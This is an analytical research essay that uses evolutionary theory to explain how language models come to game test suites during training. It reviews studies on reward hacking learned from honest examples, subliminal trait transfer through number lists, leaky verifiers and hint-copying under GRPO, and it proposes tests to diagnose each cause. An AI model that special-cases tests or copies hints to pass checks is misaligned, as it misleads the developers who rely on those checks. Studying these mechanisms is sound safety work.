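The equation comes close to capturing Sober's distinction. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, notes that biologists have traditionally separated direct from indirect selection by comparing a trait's selection gradient with its selection differential. The differential is the trait's total covariance with relative fitness, so it measures selection of the trait. The gradient estimates selection for the trait, but the estimate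 depends on which traits the regression includes. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* warns that links with unmeasured traits can prevent or reverse a predicted change. Regression also can't separate the effects of two traits that always occur together, like gaming and the unusual variable name in the earlier example.

The formula for training on shared weights has the same structure. It multiplies a table of K values by a list with one entry for each answer to each prompt. Each entry is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the pass rate, divided by N. K corresponds to G, and the list corresponds to β. Entries of K that link different answers produce correlated responses. If each prompt has separate weights, all the entries between prompts are zero. Li, Pandey and Chen do not mention Lande, but the broader link between learning and natural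 selection is not new. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) derives one law for both processes.

The parallel is limited because G describes differences among the organisms in a population, whereas K describes how one model's weights link its answers. K can therefore produce a correlated response even if no two candidates differ in the linked trait. The biological theory also rests on assumptions that have no counterpart in training. In *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out that the single-trait version, in which the response equals heritability times the selection differential, depends strongly on the parents' genetic values being normally distributed.

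Correlated response also differs from the chance drift of weights in evolution strategies and from hitchhiking when a program copies whole models, because neither drift nor hitchhiking should consistently move the same trait in the same direction across repeated runs.

### Reward hacking from data without hacks

In the multiplication task, the verifier made mistakes. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked whether a model could learn to hack from data in which every accepted answer is honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a solution had to treat the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack. Their procedure had three steps:

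1. The model wrote solutions under an additional instruction to pass the tests, even if that meant special-casing the incorrect ones. It hacked in 28 percent of its solutions.
2. The experimenters sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks. A language model judged the solutions, and Azarbal then checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
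3. They trained the model on these examples without the instruction that encouraged hacking.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A control model, trained on its own honest solutions with the instruction left in place, hacked less often than the original. Both runs used the same filter, so the increase came from removing the instruction.

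The model's reasoning before each solution suggests why. The filter judged only the final code. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the accepted examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent, according to a language model's count. In some accepted examples, it considered special-casing and then wrote honest code. The training prompts did not include the instruction, so the examples taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, which apparently made it more likely to game them.

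Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the solutions that GPT-4o-mini had written. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before, hacked less. All of them hacked more than they did when trained with the instruction left in. Examples of honest code can thus reduce hacking while the reasoning in the same examples increases it, and the net effect depends on how often the model hacked before training.

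The mechanism remains partly unclear. Several readers of the post asked for a version trained on the code without the reasoning, to show whether the reasoning causes the effect. Another reader suggested that the filter may have removed the problems where models readily hack, leaving those where they talk about hacking but don't do it. Azarbal replied that each problem had ten solutions, so an honest one was often available even where hacking was common. The post also reports that training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A reader objected that the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model trained that way may have learned to hack only when told to.

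Turner takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than only selecting among the model's behaviours. This claim goes beyond what the experiment tested. The reasoning was part of the text that the model was trained to write, so we would expect training to strengthen it. As one reader pointed out, gradient descent makes a text more probable in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve strengthening the computation that first produced it.

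Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, which needed no judge to identify hacks. They say the effect is almost certainly not why the most advanced models hack today. Still, the experiment shows that hacking can spread even when every verdict on the final code is correct.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the examples. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that part of the effect may be subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025.

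In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Cloud's group. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", which is the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then name the cat far more often than it did before training. Cloud's group found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

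A rough calculation shows why teacher and student might need a common starting point. If the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ, their outputs on any input differ by about Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. So, to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on numbers cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's. This does not guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait. A teacher that differs from the student only in its instruction has the same weights, so the argument applies only if the instruction acts like a small change to them.

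Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix whose rank limits how many independent changes it can make. One student had an 8.9 percent chance of mentioning wolves before training. This rose to 21 percent after training at rank 8 and 50 percent at rank 32, but was only 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing text placed before the question. When the experimenters left out the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13 percent of answers. No rank produced the effect for dolphins, and the Llama model they tried didn't show it.

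Their title calls the phenomenon an artifact, but LoRA is widely used, so an effect that depends on it can still matter in practice. They could not examine the training method behind the results for OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose it. Other work suggests that the particular numbers the teacher produces carry the trait. Nief and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect vanished when training ignored the places where teacher and student would have produced different outputs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed small models through pretraining and found that the teacher's first numbers became less varied as transmission improved.

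A student can acquire something different from its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express related traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. For owls and the colour crimson, the two traits tested with different teacher attitudes, this shift was similar whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or merely thought about it. The students' stated favourites, however, did depend on the teacher's attitude. Students whose teachers loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students whose teachers hated it.

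Subliminal learning matters most for selection methods in which one model writes the examples and a different one learns from them. Some versions of expert iteration, for example, train a fresh copy of the base model on the latest model's proofs. Because the two models share a starting point, the copy might inherit traits that no reader could find in those proofs. A model that trains on its own unfiltered answers doesn't change on average in the first step, so it cannot strengthen its own habits this way.

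### When no survivor has the trait

In Sober's toy, there is selection of black balls because the balls that reach the bottom are black. In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, the filter selected against hacking and accepted no hacks, so there was neither selection for hacking nor selection of it. The hacking came back during transmission, when gradient descent on 146 honest solutions produced a new set of weights. It is therefore a byproduct under the historical definition.

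The love of cats is a byproduct too, for a slightly different reason. The filter on the number lists selected neither for nor against it, and the students got it from teachers that had it before any filtering.

A perfect filter therefore controls which answers enter the training data, but not everything the model learns from them. This adds a fifth possible history to the original four for the coding company's model. The model may game the tests even though no gaming solution passed, because the company sampled solutions with an instruction that stressed passing the tests and then left that instruction out of the training examples. Sampling without the instruction, or keeping it in the training examples, might fix this. Better tests would not help, because the existing tests made no mistakes.

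## Whether adaptation needs a population at all

In the experiments with honest solutions and number lists, gradient descent gave the model its unwanted trait after filtering. Gradient descent makes most of the changes in any language model, and it works on one set of weights with no competing candidates. So far, this report has counted these changes as transmission, the part of the Price equation that covers change not due to selection. If gradient descent on a single model can produce adaptations, this overstates the role of selection among candidates. A population might still make training faster or more varied, but it would not add a kind of explanation that ordinary training lacks.

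### Fitness as a comparison

The case for requiring a population starts from the idea that fitness is relative. A black moth is fit only in comparison with moths of other colours on the same trees. Lewontin's conditions require individuals that differ, Sober defines adaptation by a trait becoming common in a population, and Godfrey-Smith's clearest Darwinian cases are populations whose members compete. With only one individual, there is nothing to compare its fitness with and no trait frequency for selection to raise.

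The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a program trains one model for one step. The old model is the only ancestor and the new one is its only descendant, so relative fitness is 1. The selection term is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is zero because relative fitness is constant. All of the change is therefore in the transmission term, however much the step improved the model.

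Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould used this reasoning against the Gaia hypothesis, which treats life and its environment on Earth as one self-regulating system. There is only one Earth and it has no offspring, so they concluded that it cannot evolve by natural selection. Arthur accepts that conclusion but holds that selection can still explain adaptation. He sees natural selection in populations as one form of a more general process, cumulative selection.

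### A lock without rivals

Arthur's argument rests on what he calls the lottery model, a general version of the combination lock. The model has a single lock, which is never copied. The lock has L wheels with b letters each. In every round, each wheel that shows a wrong letter spins with probability μ, so it finds the right letter with probability p = μ/b. At first, wheels that show the right letter stay where they are.

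The time to find the whole phrase depends on whether the wheels must be set correctly in a fixed order. In biology, changes might have to occur in a fixed order if each is useful only once the previous one is in place. Arthur compares this to turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time when every intermediate step must be an English word.

| Search | Expected rounds | With 23 wheels, 26 letters and μ = 1 |
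|---|---|---|
| All wheels in one lucky spin | b^L | 3.5 × 10³² |
| One wheel after another | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 |
| Wheels in any order | about (ln L + 0.58)/p | 97 |

The ordered search takes an average of 26 rounds per wheel, minus a small saving for rounds in which several wheels come right together. In the unordered search, all the unfinished wheels spin at once, so the search takes only as long as the slowest wheel. Doubling the number of wheels roughly doubles the time of the ordered search, adds about 18 rounds to the unordered search, and squares the time of the random search.

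These times assume that the lock never loses a correct letter. Suppose each correct wheel spins again with probability ν per round. If ν is 1/10, a wheel shows the right letter only 29 percent of the time in the long run, and the whole phrase appears in about one round in three trillion. Arthur's limit for the unordered version of this lock is about 1/550. At that value of ν, each wheel is right 22/23 of the time, and the phrase appears in more than a third of all rounds.

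He derives three conditions for cumulative selection from the model. They apply to any entity with features that can change:

1. The features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the entity persist longer than others.
3. The variation is slow enough for the entity to keep what it has gained.

Lewontin's conditions are then a special case, where the entity is a population and its state is the list of its members' traits. Another of Arthur's examples is Pando, a huge aspen grove with a single root system. Its stems last longer in good soil, and new stems come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, so good patches gradually fill with stems. If new stems could come up anywhere in the grove, the survival of stems in good patches would not make new ones more likely to come up there.

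Pando isn't a convincing case of adaptation without a population, because one can also describe it as a population of stems. Two of Arthur's other examples, the sex ratio of a species and an imaginary planet whose black and white daisies regulate its temperature, are unconvincing for the same reason. He acknowledges that both can also be described in terms of individuals. The lock does show that improvements can accumulate without a population, but it is an invented example. Among his real examples, the neural network most needs his theory.

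### Whether gradient descent varies at random

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets all three conditions. The features are the weights, which vary randomly because each step uses a random sample of the data. A state with a high loss tends to have a large gradient and so changes quickly, while a state near the optimum changes slowly and therefore persists. The learning rate keeps the variation within bounds.

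The third condition applies. If the loss for a weight s is (s − 3)², each step multiplies the weight's distance from 3 by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth per step, but at 1.1 the weight overshoots and the distance grows by a fifth per step.

It is doubtful that gradient descent meets the first condition. A wheel on the lock spins blindly, and the lock keeps a letter only because it turns out to be right. In gradient descent, the program calculates which way to change each weight. The random sample adds noise to the step, but the slope of the loss determines its average direction. The method also works without randomness, as in the earlier example with a single weight. Arthur does not count learning French as cumulative selection, because nobody learns it by speaking random gibberish to French people until they reply. By this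 standard, gradient descent should not count either.

The second condition fails in some simple cases. If a weight s has loss |s|, the gradient has the same size everywhere except at the optimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 10 reaches 0 in a hundred steps, and on the way it stays no longer at good values than at bad ones. A weight on a flat stretch with a high loss does not move. How long a state lasts depends on the slope of the loss rather than its height, so the weight improves because of the direction of its steps, not because good states outlast bad ones.

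Arthur could drop the word "random", since selection can also act on directed variation. But plain gradient descent keeps every step it takes, including those that raise the loss. Any adaptation would then come from the directed variation rather than from selection. Arthur has a good argument that accumulation doesn't require a population, but a weaker one that gradient descent is a kind of selection.

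### One equation for selection and learning

The biologist Steven Frank connects the two processes by mathematics instead. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* starts with a population and works towards a single model. Let θ be a trait or a weight. The selection term of the Price equation is Cov(w, θ). If f is the slope of the straight line that best predicts relative fitness from θ, this covariance equals f times the variance of θ. With several traits, f and the variance become a list and a table, M, like β and G in Lande's equation. Frank calls the transmission term the bias, b, and adds random noise, ξ:

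Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ.

As the members of the population become more alike, the slope f approaches the gradient at a single point, which is what gradient descent uses. The variances in M shrink towards zero, so Frank replaces M with whatever sets how far a learning method moves for a given slope. In gradient descent, this is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight. In Newton's method, it is the inverse of the curvature. Many training programs also use momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps and is included in b.

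The law is useful for comparing algorithms, but it can't be used to identify which of them produce adaptations, because it fits any series of changes. As Frank says, it is "not an empirical hypothesis". For example, if a program moved a model's weights up and down with the price of copper, we could assign the whole change to b and the equation would still hold.

Replacing M also hides a difference that matters for adaptation, which is that selection requires variation and gradient descent doesn't. Suppose relative fitness rises by 2 for each unit of either of two weights. In a population where the first weight has a variance of 0.04 and the second doesn't vary, selection raises the average of the first by 0.08 and leaves the second unchanged. Gradient descent with the same slopes and a learning rate of 0.04 raises both by 0.08. M depends on which variants exist in a population, whereas an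 engineer chooses it in gradient descent.

How we classify a gradient step also depends on which version of the Price equation we use. In the original, a step by a single model falls entirely in the transmission term. In Frank's single-model version, the same step falls in the term that came from selection. Both calculations are correct, so we can't use either to decide whether the step was selection.

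### Selection that follows the gradient

A proof that selection and gradient descent take the same steps would be stronger evidence than a shared notation. In a simple case, a parent model produces one mutant at a time by adding a small random change, δ, to its weights, with all directions equally likely. The mutant replaces the parent with a probability that rises with its fitness advantage. If the mutant does not replace the parent, the parent produces another.

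A very small mutation δ gives the mutant an advantage of ∇F · δ, where F is fitness, so only the part of δ along the gradient matters. Every mutation has a mirror image that goes equally far along the gradient but the opposite way sideways. Both are equally likely to succeed, so the sideways movements cancel on average. Uphill mutations succeed more often than downhill ones, so the average successful mutation points up the fitness gradient.

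The proof assumes that fitness doesn't depend on time or on the other members of the population. With a larger population, it still works if each mutation spreads to every member or dies out before the next one arises. It also works for several mutations at once if recombination mixes them freely and their effects are too small to change one another's chances of spreading. Real natural selection rarely meets all these conditions.

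Even when the directions agree, the lengths of the steps may not. Gradient descent takes a step twice as long on a slope twice as steep. A rule that accepts every mutant that is better than its parent gives the same average step on gentle and steep slopes. But suppose the chance of acceptance varies smoothly with the advantage, so that for small advantages it is about a + c times the advantage. The average successful step is then

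(c/a) · σ² · ∇F,

where σ² is the variance of the mutation in each weight. This is gradient ascent with a constant learning rate of cσ²/a. The match in step length therefore depends on how the program chooses between parent and mutant.

The noise also differs, because in stochastic gradient descent it comes from the training examples, and the same examples may push two weights up or down together. The weights can then drift together even if the loss has no slope in either direction on average, whereas with independent mutations they would drift separately. So two processes can take the same average step and still leave different byproducts.

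In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic studied programs that try many random changes and keep the best one. They proved that, on a smooth loss with a nonzero gradient, the best change converges on average to the step of stochastic gradient descent as the number of candidates grows without limit and the step size shrinks to zero. This happens because the loss is like a tilted plane over a short enough distance, so the best point within reach lies straight downhill, and with enough candidates, one will land near it.

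A large model would need an impossible number of random candidates for one to fall close to the gradient. About one random direction in fifteen lies within 30 degrees of the gradient in three dimensions, but fewer than one in 10³¹ does in a hundred dimensions. Yet Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network of 9,854 weights with only 20 candidates per step, and it recognised over 60 percent of handwritten digits after 800 steps. They suggest that a large network has many useful directions. Gradients from different batches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart, and the random changes that helped were no more alike than random changes in general. This kind of practical search makes progress without coming close to the gradient, so the theorem does not explain its success.

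The limit is still useful for the argument about populations, since selection and gradient descent there change the same weights by the same amounts, because those changes improve the score. It would be odd to call the result an adaptation if the program found those changes by testing candidates, but not if it found them by differentiation.

Someone who takes Sober's definition literally could answer that selection requires alternatives that were actually present and did worse. A gradient describes only how the loss would differ for slightly different models, which nobody built. This historical difference is real, but it matters little to an engineer who wants to know whether a weight changed because of its effect on the score. That is often easier to tell with plain gradient descent than with a population, because a weight that has no effect on the loss for any example has a gradient of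 zero and does not change. The same weight would drift under evolution strategies and could hitchhike in population-based training. This advantage applies to weights but not to behaviours, since one weight can affect many behaviours.

### Functions without reproduction

Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument about the functions of traits, or what traits are for. According to the selected-effects theory, which Neander helped to develop, a trait's function is the effect for which selection recently favoured it. Zebras have stripes partly because stripes deter biting flies, so deterring flies is the function of the stripes, even on a zebra whose stripes fail to do it. The traditional version of this theory covers only things that reproduce, and a weight in a neural network does not reproduce.

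Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, dropped the requirement of reproduction. In his theory, a function is an activity that contributed to differential reproduction or retention within a population. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. Garson mainly argues that this kind of history explains why a neuron is there in the same way that selection explains why an animal has stripes, and that it equally allows for malfunction.

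If retention alone were enough, too many things would have functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away before hard ones, but no biologist would say that the function of hardness is to resist erosion. Garson therefore kept the requirement of a population and added that its members must affect one another's chances of lasting. Neander replied that rocks in a pile, grinding against each other in the waves, also meet this requirement. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics offered rocks in a tumbler and rocks crashing down a mountain as counterexamples. In a later article, Garson admits that his requirements don't exclude these cases and that one of the critics has shown the need for a substantial revision.

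Requiring reproduction again would not solve the problem. Garson describes a machine, imagined by Kenneth Schaffner, that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they multiply, but their smoothness has no function. Bourrat (2021) objected that Garson's kind of population is arbitrary, since biologists also speak of selection between strains of bacteria that don't affect each other. Garson replies that whether things interact is a fact about the world, whereas an observer can draw a region's boundaries anywhere.

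Whether Garson's theory covers a single model depends on what counts as a member of the population. The members could be the model's possible answers to a prompt, which compete because their probabilities add up to 1. Reinforcement learning makes some answers more probable because of the reward they earned, and this makes others less probable. Garson accepts that trial-and-error learning can create functions, as when an infant learns which cry brings its father. Reinforcement learning on a single model seems to qualify for the same reason. Pretraining is a harder case, because the program compares the model's predictions with existing text instead of trying out answers and observing their effects.

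Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies the selected-effects theory to machine learning. He writes that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. This isn't literally true of gradient descent, which changes even a successful combination unless its gradient is zero. But his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because he draws on Nicholas Shea, who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of functions. On Shea's view, we can say what a learned trait is for without first showing that learning is a form of selection. This accommodates gradient descent better than Arthur's approach because it doesn't require random variation.

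Still, something that persists because of its effects has not necessarily been learned from feedback. Butlin repeats a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. A model that has stopped using a method earns no reward for it, and so never relearns it. The avoidance persists because it keeps the method out of the training data, even if the reward never favoured avoidance.

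Butlin also considers a network that learns to copy everything a reinforcement learner does, using examples that give the right output for each input. He thinks only the reinforcement learner is an agent, because its training responded to the later consequences of its outputs, while the network's training responded only to how well it matched the examples. Adaptation is less demanding than agency in this respect. If reward favoured a trait in the learner and the examples passed it on, the trait can still be an adaptation in the network, for the same reason that a fresh copy can inherit traits through accepted answers.

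### One zebra and one model

A company that deploys a single model will want to know why that model games the tests. Sober and Neander disagreed about whether selection can explain why an individual has a trait. Selection explains why most zebras have stripes, but it is less clear whether selection explains why one particular zebra, whom Garson calls Amadi, has them. Sober thought it does not, because selection changes the proportions of traits in a population, while Amadi's stripes come from its parents' genes and its own development.

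Neander argued that selection also makes new traits more likely to appear, as in her example of the eye. Arthur favours her side but points out that Sober agreed with her about the role of cumulative selection in producing adaptations. Garson accepts Neander's point but still sides with Sober about Amadi, since her point applies only to the population as a whole. Other philosophers think selection can explain an individual's traits, but only where competition is strong.

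Sober's view fits some choices between finished models. Suppose a company trains eight models separately and releases the one with the highest score, and that model games the tests. The choice explains why the company released a model that games the tests, but not why that model games them, since it would do so even if the company had released another. An engineer has to look at how the model was trained to explain its behavior.

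Selection among one model's answers in an early round can explain a trait that the same model has later, because the model continues to exist while training changes it. If the verifier had rejected hard-coded solutions, the same model would have trained on other examples and might never have acquired the habit of hard-coding. But if selection had not favoured stripes, other zebras would probably have survived and bred, and Amadi would never have been born.

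Population-based training is harder to classify. When the program copies model 3's weights over model 5's, we could say that selection changed model 5's behavior, or that it replaced model 5 with a second copy of model 3. In the second description, selection explains only how many copies of each model there are.

None of this changes when training ends. Butlin argues that a system that can no longer learn is still an agent if the right kind of learning produced its behaviour. Similarly, under a historical definition of adaptation, a frozen model's behaviour is still an adaptation if the right kind of selection produced it. A deployed model also writes many answers, which form a population. Even Sober would accept selection as an explanation of why the model games the tests in 34 percent of its answers when the base model did so in 10 percent, because that is a question about proportions.

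## How to test whether a fault was selected

Biologists can rarely observe the selection that produced a trait, so they infer it from the trait. Their evidence may be that the trait shows the kind of design Williams asked for, comes close to the best possible form, or evolved separately in several lineages. A developer who has kept training records can look up which candidates the program compared, how each scored and which it kept. The developer can also run the process again with one thing changed, which biologists can do only with organisms that breed quickly.

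Indirect evidence is still useful when records are missing, or for deciding what to test first. If answers with the fault score worse than other answers the model was already giving, the score probably didn't select for it. If models built from unrelated base models all acquire the same fault when trained on the same score, and rarely showed it before, selection is a plausible explanation.

Apparent good design is weaker evidence in training than in nature. Every accepted program fits the tests, whatever its origin, because the verifier discarded the programs that didn't. Base models are also trained on a great deal of code that people designed, including code that treats particular inputs as special cases. A model may therefore have learned a neat trick for passing tests from human programmers' code during pretraining.

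### Four tests

Four tests can help distinguish an adaptation from a correlated byproduct, an inherited trait and drift. The table shows the result each test should give if the fault has only one of these explanations.

| Test | Adaptation | Correlated byproduct | Inherited trait | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the fault in the base model | Rarer than after training | Rarer than after training | About as common as after training | Different by chance, in either direction |
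| Repair the score and retrain | No rise | Still rises if the linked trait still earns reward | Stays near the base rate, unless the new score penalises it | Changes in no consistent direction |
| Keep candidates at random | No consistent rise | No consistent rise | Stays near the base rate | Changes about as much as under the real score |
| Repeat with new seeds | Rises in most runs | Rises in most runs if the base model already links the traits | Near the base rate in every run | Rises in some runs and falls in others |

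Only the repair can distinguish an adaptation from a correlated byproduct, and it must stop rewarding the fault without changing the reward for anything else. If it also stops rewarding the trait linked to the fault, the fault should disappear under either explanation.

A repaired score usually selects against the fault, because answers with the fault now lose to others. Even a fault that was entirely inherited may therefore become rarer after the repair. That decline would show that the new score works, but not that the old one caused the fault.

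The random control shows what training does when the score has no influence. The program keeps as many candidates as before but chooses them at random. Zhang and colleagues ran a control of this kind in GENOME by choosing survivors at random. Xu and colleagues' selection-only experiment doesn't qualify as a random control because it still copied models according to their scores.

A difference from the random control can have more than one cause. In *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, Gao (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning merely by rewarding whichever answer a model gives most often. The gap between training with true and random rewards therefore includes both this effect and the benefit of rewarding correct answers. Similarly, a fault that was already the model's most common answer might spread because training made the model more consistent. An extra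 run that rewards the most common answer would help check this.

Repeating the training run with new seeds is the most direct test for drift, but an adaptation does not have to appear in every run. If a trick starts with an answer that the model writes once in a million samples, selection can favour the trick only in runs that happen to produce that answer.

### A model that passes only the visible tests

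Suppose the coding company's prompts include a few visible tests, and its verifier runs only those. The company also has hidden tests not used in training. It finds that the trained model often writes programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. The figures below are invented to show how the four tests work together.

| Model | Correct | Passes only the visible tests | Fails the visible tests |
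|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| After training | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The base model already had the fault before training, but much more rarely. The fault made up a tenth of the programs that passed the visible tests. An exact filter would have kept this proportion, so with 90 percent of programs passing, the fault would have reached 9 percent of all programs. The other 21 percentage points need another explanation. The company should make this comparison separately for each problem, because pooled figures can mislead. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication task, an exact filter alone would have raised the overall share of wrong answers among accepted ones by 5.7 percentage points.

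The company repairs the score by adding the hidden tests to the verifier, then trains again from the same base model. The fault now ends at 1 percent, whereas it rose to 30 percent under the visible tests alone, so the weak tests were necessary for the rise. The repair is fairly narrow, because a model can still earn reward by reading the test file to debug honestly. If copying had spread only because it was tied to reading the test file, it would probably have risen again, though less, since the hidden tests now work against it.

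**The random control.** Because 40 percent of the base model's programs had passed the visible tests, the company trains five models on a random 40 percent of their programs. The fault ends at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent. The average is 5 percent, compared with about 30 percent under selection by the visible tests, so that selection added about 25 percentage points. The repair prevented 29 points, which is more because the repaired verifier also pushed the fault below its original rate. If the random control had also ended near 30 percent, the company would have had to look at how it made the training examples. For instance, it might have sampled programs with an instruction that it then removed, as in Azarbal's experiment.

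Five runs with new seeds and the original verifier end at 26, 28, 30, 31 and 35 percent, all higher than every random control. If the method of choosing made no difference, this result would have a 1 in 252 chance of occurring.

The results show that the visible tests selected faulty programs over programs that failed the tests, but not over correct programs. Faulty programs may have become more common relative to correct ones because the fault works on hard problems that the model can rarely solve, or because the same shortcut works on many problems. Comparing faulty and correct programs on each problem would test the first explanation, and training a separate copy of the model on each problem would test the second.

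### Leaky and hardened tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made a similar comparison with errors that occur naturally in a test suite. The tests came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 further tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 problems. One set of runs used the original "leaky" tests for the reward, and the other used the extra "hardened" tests. Each set had five seeds and 400 training steps.

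Before training, Zhang specified the main comparison and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest difference that would count as unimportant. On problems held out from training, the models trained on hardened tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on leaky tests (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The leaky tests had given 8.37 points more reward during training, but this made little or no difference to what the models could do.

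The base model's false passes before training largely predicted where false passes would occur during training. Zhang sampled sixteen programs per problem from the base model and calculated how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this figure and the share of false passes in training was 0.80. On problems where the base model had shown false passes, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. The overall share of false passes hardly changed during training. It was 14.5 percent in the first quarter and 15.2 percent in the last, and it did not grow in a preregistered continuation to twice the length.

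In a later exploratory analysis, Zhang sampled the base models of three families on the problems with the most persistent errors. In 9 of 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of the base models' false passes as of the trained models' false passes. Someone who saw only the trained models might have interpreted the same errors in three families as convergent adaptation.

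Zhang concludes that the evidence is consistent with the filter selecting errors the models already made, rather than the models learning them. In the table's terms, the errors were inherited. The leaky tests favoured programs with these errors over the programs they rejected, but did not make the errors more common among accepted programs over time. Li, Pandey and Chen note that their own result differs, because training in their study suppressed wrong answers specific to one prompt.

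The two sets of runs differed only in their tests, so a consistent difference between them could be attributed to the tests, but not specifically to false passes. The hardened tests replaced the original ones, with none of the originals remaining on 313 of 378 problems, and they also rejected some good programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the Qwen runs that had failed the extra tests, and could confirm only 48 percent as wrong (95 percent interval, 36 to 60). Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or differences in convention.

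The main outcome was also success on new problems, which can stay the same while the kinds of failure change. On 47 held-out problems with leaky tests, models trained on hardened tests did 1.6 points better, but Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and five problems accounted for 60 percent of the difference. The study had no random control. Adding one would have needed care, because Shao and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, found that random rewards can greatly improve mathematics scores through a bias in how GRPO limits its updates. The results cover models of at most 1.5 billion weights, so they don't rule out growth in larger models or with much longer training.

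### Higher acceptance and lower correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a case where a fault took over. A Qwen model with half a billion weights had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last pair of the answer. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but errors before it, so a model could pass by copying the hint.

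The experimenters first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then used GRPO for 20 rounds, or 320 answers in total. In some runs, they also audited accepted answers to see whether they were fully correct, and applied a correction that made the wrong ones less probable. The table gives averages over five seeds, except in the first row, which describes their common starting point.

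| Model | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds without audits. An exact filter could not have lowered correctness, because it makes every accepted answer more probable. The drop must have come from the way GRPO changed the shared weights.

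The paper's theory suggests how this can happen. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are hacks. If training follows the exact gradient of p, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²].

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, each taken as a group. The first term in the brackets is positive if weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the share of hacks if the gradients stay the same.

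In the simplest case, a model has one prompt, one answer of each kind and a separate logit for each answer. The rate is then (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer. The more common answer gains on the other, even though both earn the same reward. In the digit experiment, hacks were more common at the start, at 39.1 percent compared with 30.5 percent for correct answers. In a simulation with simpler models, correctness fell throughout training when hacks were initially half of the accepted answers, rose when they were a tenth, and rose then fell when they were three tenths. Changing only the features of the rejected answers could also change whether correctness fell, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the starting proportions.

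Selection by the verifier can therefore explain why hacks replaced rejected answers, but not directly why they replaced correct ones. That part of the change counts as transmission. Copying also began before GRPO, because the experimenters had already trained the model to do it.

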